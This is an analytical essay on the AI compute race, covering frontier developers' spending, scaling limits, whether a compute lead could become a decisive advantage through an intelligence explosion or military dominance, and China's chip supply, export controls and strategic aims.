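Revenue of $830 billion a year is less far-fetched than it sounds. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which thezvi calls a slowdown in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Even at that pace, it would reach $830 billion a year in about 20 months. No company that large has kept growing that fast, but Anthropic has already committed itself to part of the increase. Its five largest compute deals will together cost an average of about $103 billion a year. At the second quarter's ratio of compute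 spending to revenue, it needs over $200 billion a year in revenue just to support them.

One developer can plausibly spend ten times as much in the next few years, mostly by taking a larger share of the market, but the whole industry can't unless AI transforms the economy first. Capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and a tenfold rise would take it to nearly 10%. Google expects its servers to last six years, so an industry that kept spending $10 trillion a year would eventually have to earn at least that much every year to replace what wore out, before paying for electricity or staff. At Anthropic's ratio, it would need to earn about $20 trillion a year, close to a fifth of world output.

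### Why growth could stay fast

Customers currently want more tokens than developers can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) roughly estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. The price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% in 2026 by May. This shortage gives investors a reason to keep building whether or not they believe in AGI.

Developers can also get past the size limit of any one site by linking several. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro on more than one cluster, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Distance isn't much of an obstacle, because a signal takes only about 55 milliseconds to go round an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre. Sites across the whole United States could synchronise in 110 milliseconds, or about 240 million times in 300 days,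 which Epoch AI calculated would allow a training run of 6e31 FLOP. The sites would need far more cable between them, but that costs little compared with the chips.

Better chips reduce both the cost of a training run and the power it needs. Computing per dollar improves 49% a year, or about 4.4-fold over 3.7 years. Extending a run from three months to the 8.6-month limit adds a factor of nearly three. To reach the original 400-fold increase, spending on chips for a single run would still have to grow about 30-fold. The expansion of Colossus to 200,000 chips cost nearly $10 billion in hardware, so the 2e29 run would need about $300 billion in hardware by 2029. At the slow rate, the run would happen in 2032, and further chip improvements would reduce that to about $100 billion. Companies already spend both amounts in total, but not on one training run. GPT-5 also showed that a developer can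 sometimes get a better model from a smaller run, which makes spending that much on one run harder to justify.

### What to look for by 2028

The two rates soon give very different results. In the table, the fast column assumes that run length has stopped growing and that the leading developers' share of the world's chips grows by half every year. The spending row starts from TrendForce's forecast for 2027, and the revenue row assumes that Anthropic's compute grows at each rate and still earns $2.08 per dollar.

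| Observation | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run by July 2028 | About 6e28 FLOP | About 8e27 FLOP |
| Annual growth in the world's AI compute | At least 3.3 times | About 2.5 times |
| Capital expenditure of the nine cloud companies in 2028 | Over $3 trillion | About $2.5 trillion |
| Anthropic's annual rate of revenue in late 2028 | About $900 billion | About $230 billion |

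The size of the largest training run would most directly settle which prediction is right, since the two differ eightfold, but developers may well keep it secret. Chip sales and company accounts are public and will show earlier whether there is enough money and memory.

Hyperion offers another check, because outsiders can watch it being built. If it opens on schedule in January 2028 and a developer uses all of it for one run until July, the run will reach about 2.3e28 FLOP, or 4.6e28 with 8-bit arithmetic. Both figures are below the fast rate, so to keep up with that rate, developers would by then have to train single models across several of the world's largest sites.

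## Whether a compute lead would give a decisive advantage

More chips are useful for many things, but a race to AGI makes sense only if a lead in chips can become an advantage that no rival can overcome. For that, four things have to be true:

1. More compute produces more capable AI.
2. More capable AI speeds up AI research.
3. The leader stays ahead long enough to use its lead.
4. Better AI brings military dominance.

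If each of the four claims had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only 24%. They are connected, though, because a fast enough intelligence explosion would make the last two more likely. Still, strong evidence that compute improves AI doesn't show that a compute lead would be decisive.

### What more compute buys

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-5 scores 150 on it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Progress sped up at about the time developers moved more compute into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

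Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use Epoch AI's data to estimate how the index responds to training compute. Their estimate implies that doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points and that ten times as much adds about 15. At the current pace of progress, a country with the same methods as its rival would be about four months ahead with twice the training compute, and about 13 months ahead with ten times as much. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be decisive. To get that from compute alone, a country would need 9 times as much as its rival for a one-year lead and 640 times as much for a three-year lead.

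Even this estimate may overstate the effect of compute, because it compares different models, and those with more compute often had better methods too. Having the most compute also doesn't guarantee the best model. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, scored 146.9 in July 2025, slightly less than OpenAI's o3-pro had scored a month earlier. In July 2026 xAI and Meta, which own two of the world's largest data centres, released models that scored about 154. A week later Moonshot, a much smaller Chinese company, released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. New data centres take time to affect released models, so xAI and Meta may yet benefit from theirs.

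Developers also now spend more compute on running models. A developer pays for pretraining once, and it improves every later answer, but longer reasoning adds a cost each time a customer asks a question. More efficient chips and software have offset some of that cost. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold.

As running models becomes more important, a country's total stock of chips matters more and its largest cluster matters less. Estimates from 2023 that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply that a country four months behind could do as much AI work as the leader by running two to four times as many copies of its weaker model, though only for work that model can do. But a trailing country with fewer chips would have both a worse model and fewer copies of it.

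### From better AI to faster research

The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones. In Aschenbrenner's version, hundreds of millions of AI systems working as researchers compress a decade of algorithmic progress, a gain of at least 100,000-fold, into one year.

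Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or compute. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

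They estimate the first by comparing how fast algorithmic efficiency and research effort have grown. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so the first is about 1. The third is about 6.5, assuming better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in training compute. The second must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

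The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by then Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain from a similar generation of models. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and reaching the threshold would have taken almost a twelvefold gain. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since a survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or 2–4% a point.

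This result is easy to overturn, though. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. All else equal, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and a fourfold gain would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. The authors call their calculation very rough and think the feedback is getting stronger. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

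AI developers are using AI much more in their own research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that, according to ratings made by its own models, Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems have to reproduce published research. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve fifteen months later.

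None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. An AI system can lead a quarter of the projects while people do the work that determines the overall pace. Staff surveys are weak evidence too. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of one in an earlier risk report, partly because of the survey's small sample and how it framed the questions. But it also criticised the company for overlooking that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it.

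AI appeared less useful in a test on a real optimisation problem. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% gain. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder.

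*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. If this is right, a new model will bring a burst of easy improvements, after which progress will again depend on people. A better model might also make harder improvements, so the contest is poor evidence of what agents will be able to do in two years.

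### Why experiments could limit the loop

A test of a new training method can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. Anthropic has already run into a similar problem, because Claude writes code faster than its staff can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

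The speedup from AI follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does 80% of a research project instantly and the other 20% takes as long as before, the project takes a fifth of the time. If experiments and human review take up 40% of the time, even infinitely fast AI can't make the project more than 2.5 times faster. But better researchers might need fewer experiments or learn more from small ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well research labour can replace compute was inconclusive.

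This uncertainty complicates any plan to win the race with chips. If experiments are the main limit, the country with more chips does research faster, but AI researchers alone can't produce an explosion. If clever ideas can replace most experiments, an explosion is more likely, but a country with fewer chips could have one too. A compute lead matters most somewhere in between, or if the new methods work only at a very large scale. Past algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones, which is some evidence for that last possibility.

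Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds another limit, which he calls generation time, the time it takes to complete one round of improvement. It can be seconds for the software around a model, months for pretraining and decades for a new way of making chips. Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. In theory, infinitely many generations would then fit into a year. But if no generation can take less than a month, progress settles at one generation a month, which is still six times faster than at the start.

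Ord expects generation time to reach some minimum and AI progress to level off later, as it approaches the limits of its hardware, algorithms or data. This would give a rival a chance to catch up, though an intelligence explosion could still be harmful.

### How long a lead lasts

Chinese models lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The ECI can be used to measure the lag for individual models. Each model in this table had the highest score of any Chinese model when it was released.

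| Chinese model | ECI | First American model to score at least as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

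The lag seems to have shortened since late 2025, but the scores aren't precise enough to be sure. Kimi K3's 90% range runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would put it three to seven months behind. The table also leaves out models that American developers have finished but not released, so the true lag is probably longer.

Leads are short partly because ideas spread. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, developers train models on the outputs of a rival's model, and spies steal secrets. Just knowing that something works also helps rivals reproduce it. OpenAI didn't publish the full method behind its first reasoning models, but DeepSeek released a comparable model four months after they came out.

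Some of these leaks might stop during an intelligence explosion. AIs doing the research wouldn't take jobs with competitors, and a developer could keep their discoveries secret. But anyone who stole the models' weights would have the same AI researchers.

A lead could also become much more valuable without getting any longer. Suppose the leader is four months ahead when its AI systems make its research five times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made 20 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The gap is then about 23 ECI points instead of about 5. That is roughly the difference between GPT-4o, from May 2024, and Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025.

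But in calendar time, the rival is still only four months behind. If it speeds up as much as the leader did, the gap stays at 20 months' worth of progress until the leader's progress levels off. The rival can then catch up within about four months. Catching up would take longer if the rival had fewer chips, and it might never happen if the leader sabotaged the rival's data centres. A leader who wants a permanent advantage therefore has to stop the rival from following, or turn better AI into power before the rival catches up.

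### From better AI to military dominance

Aschenbrenner's main precedent for a decisive lead is the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. He thinks a lead of one to three years in AI could be as decisive, and twenty months' worth of AI progress falls within that range. But progress in research is not the same as progress in weapons. The stealth aircraft that bombed Baghdad had first flown ten years earlier, and the coalition spent months moving its forces into position. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

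At a US Senate hearing in March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND set out a wider range of dangers. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, lists them as:

- a sudden "wonder weapon" that gives a decisive advantage to whoever has it first
- broader changes in economic or military strength that shift the balance of power
- weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people without expert knowledge
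- AI systems that act independently of people
- instability while countries compete to build AGI

Only the wonder weapon gives a country a strong reason to be first by a few months. A shift in the balance of power could be just as important, but it would usually take years, and Ding's work suggests it would depend more on adoption than invention. The last three dangers could threaten the winner of a race as well as the loser, and racing might make them worse.

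Hacking is the most likely wonder weapon because it doesn't require a factory. Mitre asks what the government would do if a company's next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Those programmers could look for flaws in a rival's power grid, weapons and communications. But the rival would be using its own AI to find and fix the same flaws, and it could disconnect its most important systems. An attacker would also have to be confident that it could disable every means of nuclear retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called the "dead hand" to retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders.

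Finding and destroying the weapons themselves would be even harder. Suppose a country has 100 warheads on submarines and mobile launchers, and a surprise attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, there is still a 63% chance that at least one survives. A missile defence that stopped 95% of the survivors would reduce the chance of any warhead getting through to about 5%. A government might still be unwilling to take a 5% risk of losing a city, and it couldn't fully test the attack or the defence in advance. Warheads on the same submarine would survive or be destroyed together, so the retaliation could also involve many warheads.

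The defender could respond by building decoys, adding launchers or moving them more often. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome such countermeasures. They also cite the argument that spies would soon erase any advantage.

Somebody would then have to build the new weapons. A superintelligence might design a network of submarine-tracking sensors in a week, but factories would have to make them, ships would have to place them across the oceans, and the navy would have to learn to trust them. If this took even two years, a rival four months behind would have plenty of time to respond. Aschenbrenner would answer that AI would speed up manufacturing too. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in a decade.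 At that rate, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. This is the strongest argument for a decisive advantage, but it depends on factories and armed forces changing almost as fast as software.

An advantage can be dangerous without being decisive. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each think they were stronger. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming attack could make a country quick to use its nuclear weapons in a crisis, even if the attack wouldn't have worked. The country might also let AI decide when to launch. A country could therefore win the race to superintelligence without gaining control over its rival, and be less safe than before.

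### What evidence would settle it

The easiest claim to check in public is that AI is speeding up AI research. If Claude and similar systems are doing an ever larger share of the work, the best ECI score should soon rise much faster than 14 points a year. The claim about military dominance is the hardest to check, because governments would keep the best evidence secret and an exercise can't fully reproduce a nuclear attack.

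| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| More compute produces more capable AI | The developers with the largest training runs regularly release the best models | Smaller runs keep producing better models, as GPT-5 probably did |
| More capable AI speeds up AI research | Controlled tests show that each ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive | AI does most of the research, but scores still rise by about 14 points a year |
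| The leader stays ahead long enough | The Chinese lag grows to more than a year, or the leader's unreleased models are far ahead of its public ones | Chinese developers keep matching American models within four to seven months |
| Better AI brings military dominance | AI tracks submarines continuously in exercises, and new weapons go from design to use within months | Cheap countermeasures defeat the new sensors, and new weapons still take years to build |

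## China's computing power and its aims

Even if a lead in AI would be decisive, the United States has to race only if China can compete and wants to. There is fairly good evidence that China has about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States, and too few advanced chips to catch up this decade. China's intentions are harder to judge, but so far its government has put much more visible effort into spreading AI through the economy than into reaching AGI first.

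### How much compute China has

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to a 27 October 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI uses customs records and estimates of domestic production, so it counts chips by the country they end up in, including those China makes itself.

Many people still quote an older split of 75% to 15%, as MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) did in February. Those figures appear to come from Epoch AI's database of large clusters, which covers only part of the world's computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the database's Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The difference between 15% and 10% probably reflects the change of method, and doesn't show that China's share has fallen.

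None of these figures shows who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts them by owner, but that doesn't help much, since most frontier developers rent. If a Chinese developer rents servers in Malaysia from an American cloud company, the chips appear under Malaysia in the customs data and under the American company in the ownership data.

### The Horinger data centre

The best public study of a large Chinese computing site is Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, published on 6 November 2026. It puts the campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. Huawei, which designs most of China's AI chips, owns the chips there. The campus has about 7% of the 1.11 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gave for xAI's site in August, and about 5% of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI estimated for xAI's site by November.

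Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI measured the site's cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much heat it could remove, and inferred how much power the buildings could use. The estimate for four densely cooled buildings was 286 megawatts in total, and three of them were running. The site's electrical substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, so the estimate is plausible. The analysts judged when a building had opened by looking for parked cars, water vapour and the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in the images.

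Satellite images don't show the chips, so Epoch AI estimated their number from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay before installation. Its estimate for Horinger was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. It also assumed that the racks were about 76% full, the rate reported for the surrounding district. Even if they were completely full, Horinger would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's computing power.

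The campus had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and has grown quickly since. Epoch AI projects that it will have 141,000 in early 2028, but expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by then, 26 times as many.

One campus isn't enough to show how much computing power China has, and Epoch AI's data-centre records cover only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. But official Chinese figures suggest the same conclusion. Inner Mongolia, one of the main regions for new data centres, reported 363,000 petaflops of computing capacity in August 2026, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). If officials count operations in the 16-bit format, in which an H100 does about one petaflop, the whole region has a third of Colossus 2's August capacity.

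### Plenty of power, too few chips

Horinger uses 18% as much power as Colossus 2 but has only 7% as much computing, so it gets about 40% as much computing from each watt. This inefficiency is less of a problem for China than for most countries. Data centres at Horinger pay about five US cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, a local official told the news agency EFE. Developers plan almost 90 data centres in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, and Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*, which relays a CNN report, mentions no public opposition of the kind that American projects face.

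Envision, a Chinese wind-turbine company, built the first 120 megawatts of a campus there in less than a year, at a fifth of the cost of comparable American projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. It plans to expand the campus to 800 megawatts by the end of 2027. Its wind farms have a capacity of 420 megawatts and produce 35–40% of that on average, so they should supply 60–70% of the 240 megawatts that the first two phases need.

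Chinese announcements can greatly exceed what has been built. When Envision's Ulanqab campus opened in August, the state-run newspaper Global Times called it the world's largest single AI computing facility, with room for a million chips. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, the campus's first 120 megawatts would hold about 57,000 H100-equivalents. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) also cited a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek wants to add a gigawatt in the same city.

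Cheap electricity can make up for inefficient chips but not for a shortage of chips. Matching Colossus 2's August capacity with the chips used at Horinger would take about 2.3 gigawatts, which China could supply. But it would also take more computing power than all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026 can provide.

Yet many of China's chips are idle. Tencent, a technology company, estimates that Chinese computing centres use their AI chips less than 30% of the time on average, according to ABC Color. A country can have idle chips and still have a shortage if the idle ones are too scattered or too hard to program for the developers who want more.

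### Why Huawei can't make more

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Most of the gap comes from shortages of advanced lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory.

Lithography prints circuits onto silicon with light. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slow and expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

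Yield, the share of chips that work, makes this worse. One defect can ruin a chip, so large chips fail much more often than small ones. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, but only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work with the same density of defects. This probably explains why Huawei reduced each processor die from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to 400 in the new Ascend 950. In Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%.

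The tightest limit at the moment is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it in late 2024, before new American controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of this year's production shows how few of Huawei's chips use Chinese HBM:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
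| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory production is growing fast, and on optimistic assumptions Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia should be making nearly 100 million a year by 2028.

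These comparisons count only arithmetic speed. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for some uses, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028. Huawei also connects far more chips into one system, up to 8,192 in its newest design. But its software is much harder to use. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after even Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a run.

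### Export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that had slower links between chips. A year later the United States restricted those too, and Nvidia introduced the H20, which was far slower at arithmetic but had fast memory. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well. The controls also stop Chinese designers from having advanced chips made at TSMC, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains, though Huawei had already obtained about $500 million worth of processors from TSMC through another company, Sophgo.

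US export policy then became less consistent. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia sold none there in the following quarter, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports. That summer the administration agreed to let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow exports of the H200, a much stronger chip, and officials revised the rules in January 2026.

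Even so, few H200s seem to have reached China. Testimony in July 2026 described the exports as "minimal". This may be because Chinese companies have almost nowhere to use the chips without defying either Washington or Beijing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, American regulators require Chinese customers to use their H200s only inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

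The H200 decision could still matter more than anything Huawei does in the next few years. China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a tenth of the world's total. If China added only the chips it made itself in 2026, perhaps 1.1 million H100-equivalents, while the world added 33 million, its share would fall to about 6%. An extra three million H200s, each as fast as an H100, would raise that share to 11–12%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that a sale of that size would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

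### Smuggling, renting and copying

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Trade records give the estimate some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The range is wide because the evidence comes largely from indictments, news reports and mismatches like this one. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine export controls significantly.

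Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips abroad. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* notes that American rules generally allow this, subject to checks on who the companies are and what they use the chips for. Rented chips are as good for training as owned ones, but the American government could cut off access to them much more easily than it could recover chips already in China.

Copying models is a way around the shortage of chips. Stolen weights are easy to carry because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

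Distillation is cheaper and doesn't require a break-in. A developer sends a rival's model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. The new model learns how the original responds, including some of its reasoning if that is visible, but the developer still needs a capable model to start from and the compute to train it. It also can't distil a model that its rival keeps for internal use.

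Neither method supplies the chips to run the model. If China stole the best American model tomorrow, it could run about a seventh as many copies as the United States. That would be enough for espionage or hacking, but a serious handicap in an intelligence explosion.

### Whether the controls work

Critics of the controls point to how quickly Chinese companies have taken over their home market. Nvidia had 66% of China's market for AI chips in 2024, and Bernstein analysts expect that to fall to about 8%, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, measured by rated speed. Chinese developers have also begun training models on domestic chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim discussed in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek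 Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

A larger market share doesn't necessarily mean more computing power, because Huawei's share would rise if Nvidia left. Huawei's production is growing, from about 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, but about a third of this year's chips depend on foreign HBM. A Huawei executive's claim that domestic companies have largely overcome the American curbs is hard to reconcile with output at 4% of Nvidia's.

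The gap between individual chips had also been narrowing but is now widening again. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that it had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold when the 910C was China's best chip. Epoch AI now expects it to reach 17.5-fold next year. Some of that increase comes from comparing the newer chips in 4-bit arithmetic, where Nvidia has made its largest gains.

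The export controls increase demand for Chinese chips while limiting the supply. Without them, Chinese developers would buy more from Nvidia, but Huawei could have its processors made at TSMC and buy all the Korean memory it wanted. The effect on supply looks much larger for the rest of this decade. After that the balance could change, because guaranteed customers give Chinese factories a reason to expand, and developers with no alternative will help Huawei fix its software. People who expect AGI by 2030 therefore have more reason to support the controls than people who expect it in the 2040s.

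### Taiwan

The United States and China both depend on chips from Taiwan. The island makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, such as processors, according to the Insurance Journal (2026), and TSMC makes nearly all of the AI processors that American companies use. But China's economy as a whole is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in semiconductor supply as that of the United States, according to Epoch AI, which traced chips through the industries that use them.

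In AI, the United States is much more exposed than China to a war over Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry, and that China would struggle to use what was left without the cooperation of TSMC's engineers. Chinese factories would suffer from blockades and shortages but could probably keep producing.

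Such a war would at first freeze the American lead rather than reverse it. The United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei could make about a million a year with Chinese memory in 2028, and at that rate China would need more than a decade to match the American stock. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China might make that many in a single year. The American stock will be much larger by then, but the longer TSMC remains irreplaceable, the more China could gain if its production were lost. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* makes a similar point about the slow progress of new factories in the United States.

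If Chinese leaders thought AGI was two or three years away, destroying Taiwan's chip factories would be a poor way to win the race, because it would leave the United States with most of the world's chips. They might still threaten the island to slow the Americans down. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

### What China wants

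Some Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has called it the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in September 2025 of going beyond AGI to superintelligence. These statements are good evidence of what the companies want, but they do not show that the Chinese government has an AGI project. OpenAI said the same for years without being part of an American government project.

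Official texts are more ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The statement reads as an early commitment to AGI only under the first translation, and is otherwise unremarkable.

The state's largest computing programme is East Data, West Computing. It began in 2022 and moves data processing from the crowded east to regions with cheap land and electricity. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites Chinese government documents that set a national target of 300 exaflops for 2025. The programme's eight hubs hold over 80% of China's AI computing capacity, according to National Data Administration figures reported in OKDiario's *Bajo tierra, en cuevas, y entrenando también inteligencia artificial*.

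The government chooses where China's data centres go and connects them, but many separate organisations decide what to run. The tenants at Horinger include China Mobile, the Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank, and one company there rents out computing power for cloud gaming and AI-generated video. This mix of uses suggests that the data centres are not the foundation of a national AGI project.

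China's clearest statement of AI policy is the AI Plus plan, which its cabinet, the State Council, issued in August 2025. The plan sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Xi Jinping also personally encourages companies to release cheap open models, according to a BBC report relayed in Antena 3's *Cursa AI dintre China și SUA se dă în stepele Mongoliei*. This suggests that he does not see the best models as decisive weapons.

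China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they can't finance an American-style buildout from sales. The state could make up the difference, but there is no public sign that it has done so for one AGI effort. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) warns that by focusing on chips and frontier models, Washington overstates American strengths and overlooks China's, such as raw materials, telecoms networks and the devices that AI will run on. If adoption is the goal, China's position is much better than its share of compute suggests.

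Beijing's treatment of Nvidia may be the most revealing evidence of China's aims. Beijing discourages its companies from using Nvidia's H200 chips at home, which gives up computing power now in return for independence later. A government that expected AGI within two years, and believed the winner would dominate, would buy every H200 it could get. Beijing may also fear hidden controls in American chips, or want a better bargain, but it seems to be preparing for a long competition.

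All of this could change, especially if Beijing came to believe that the United States was racing to AGI. Official plans wouldn't mention a secret project, and data centres built for banks can also be used to train models.

### How a Chinese AGI project would show

A serious national project would need a large part of the country's chips. Half of the end-of-2025 stock would be about a million H100-equivalents, or twelve times the computing power at Horinger. If the government pooled existing sites, satellite images would not reveal it, because the buildings would look the same whoever was using them. The signs would be commercial. Companies would lose access to chips they had rented, rental prices would rise, and several developers would work on one model instead of releasing their own.

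Restrictions on staff would be easier to notice. In 2025 the press reported that DeepSeek had limited foreign travel for some employees. Similar rules at every leading developer, or researchers from rival companies moving to the same closed site, would be much stronger evidence of a national project than one company protecting its secrets.

Chinese developers currently publish detailed papers and release the weights of many of their best models. If several stopped at about the same time, that would be another sign. In 1942, Flerov inferred that fission research had become secret because physicists abroad had stopped publishing on it, and foreign researchers could infer the same about Chinese AI. But the developers could also stop for commercial reasons, since American companies keep their best models closed to protect their profits.

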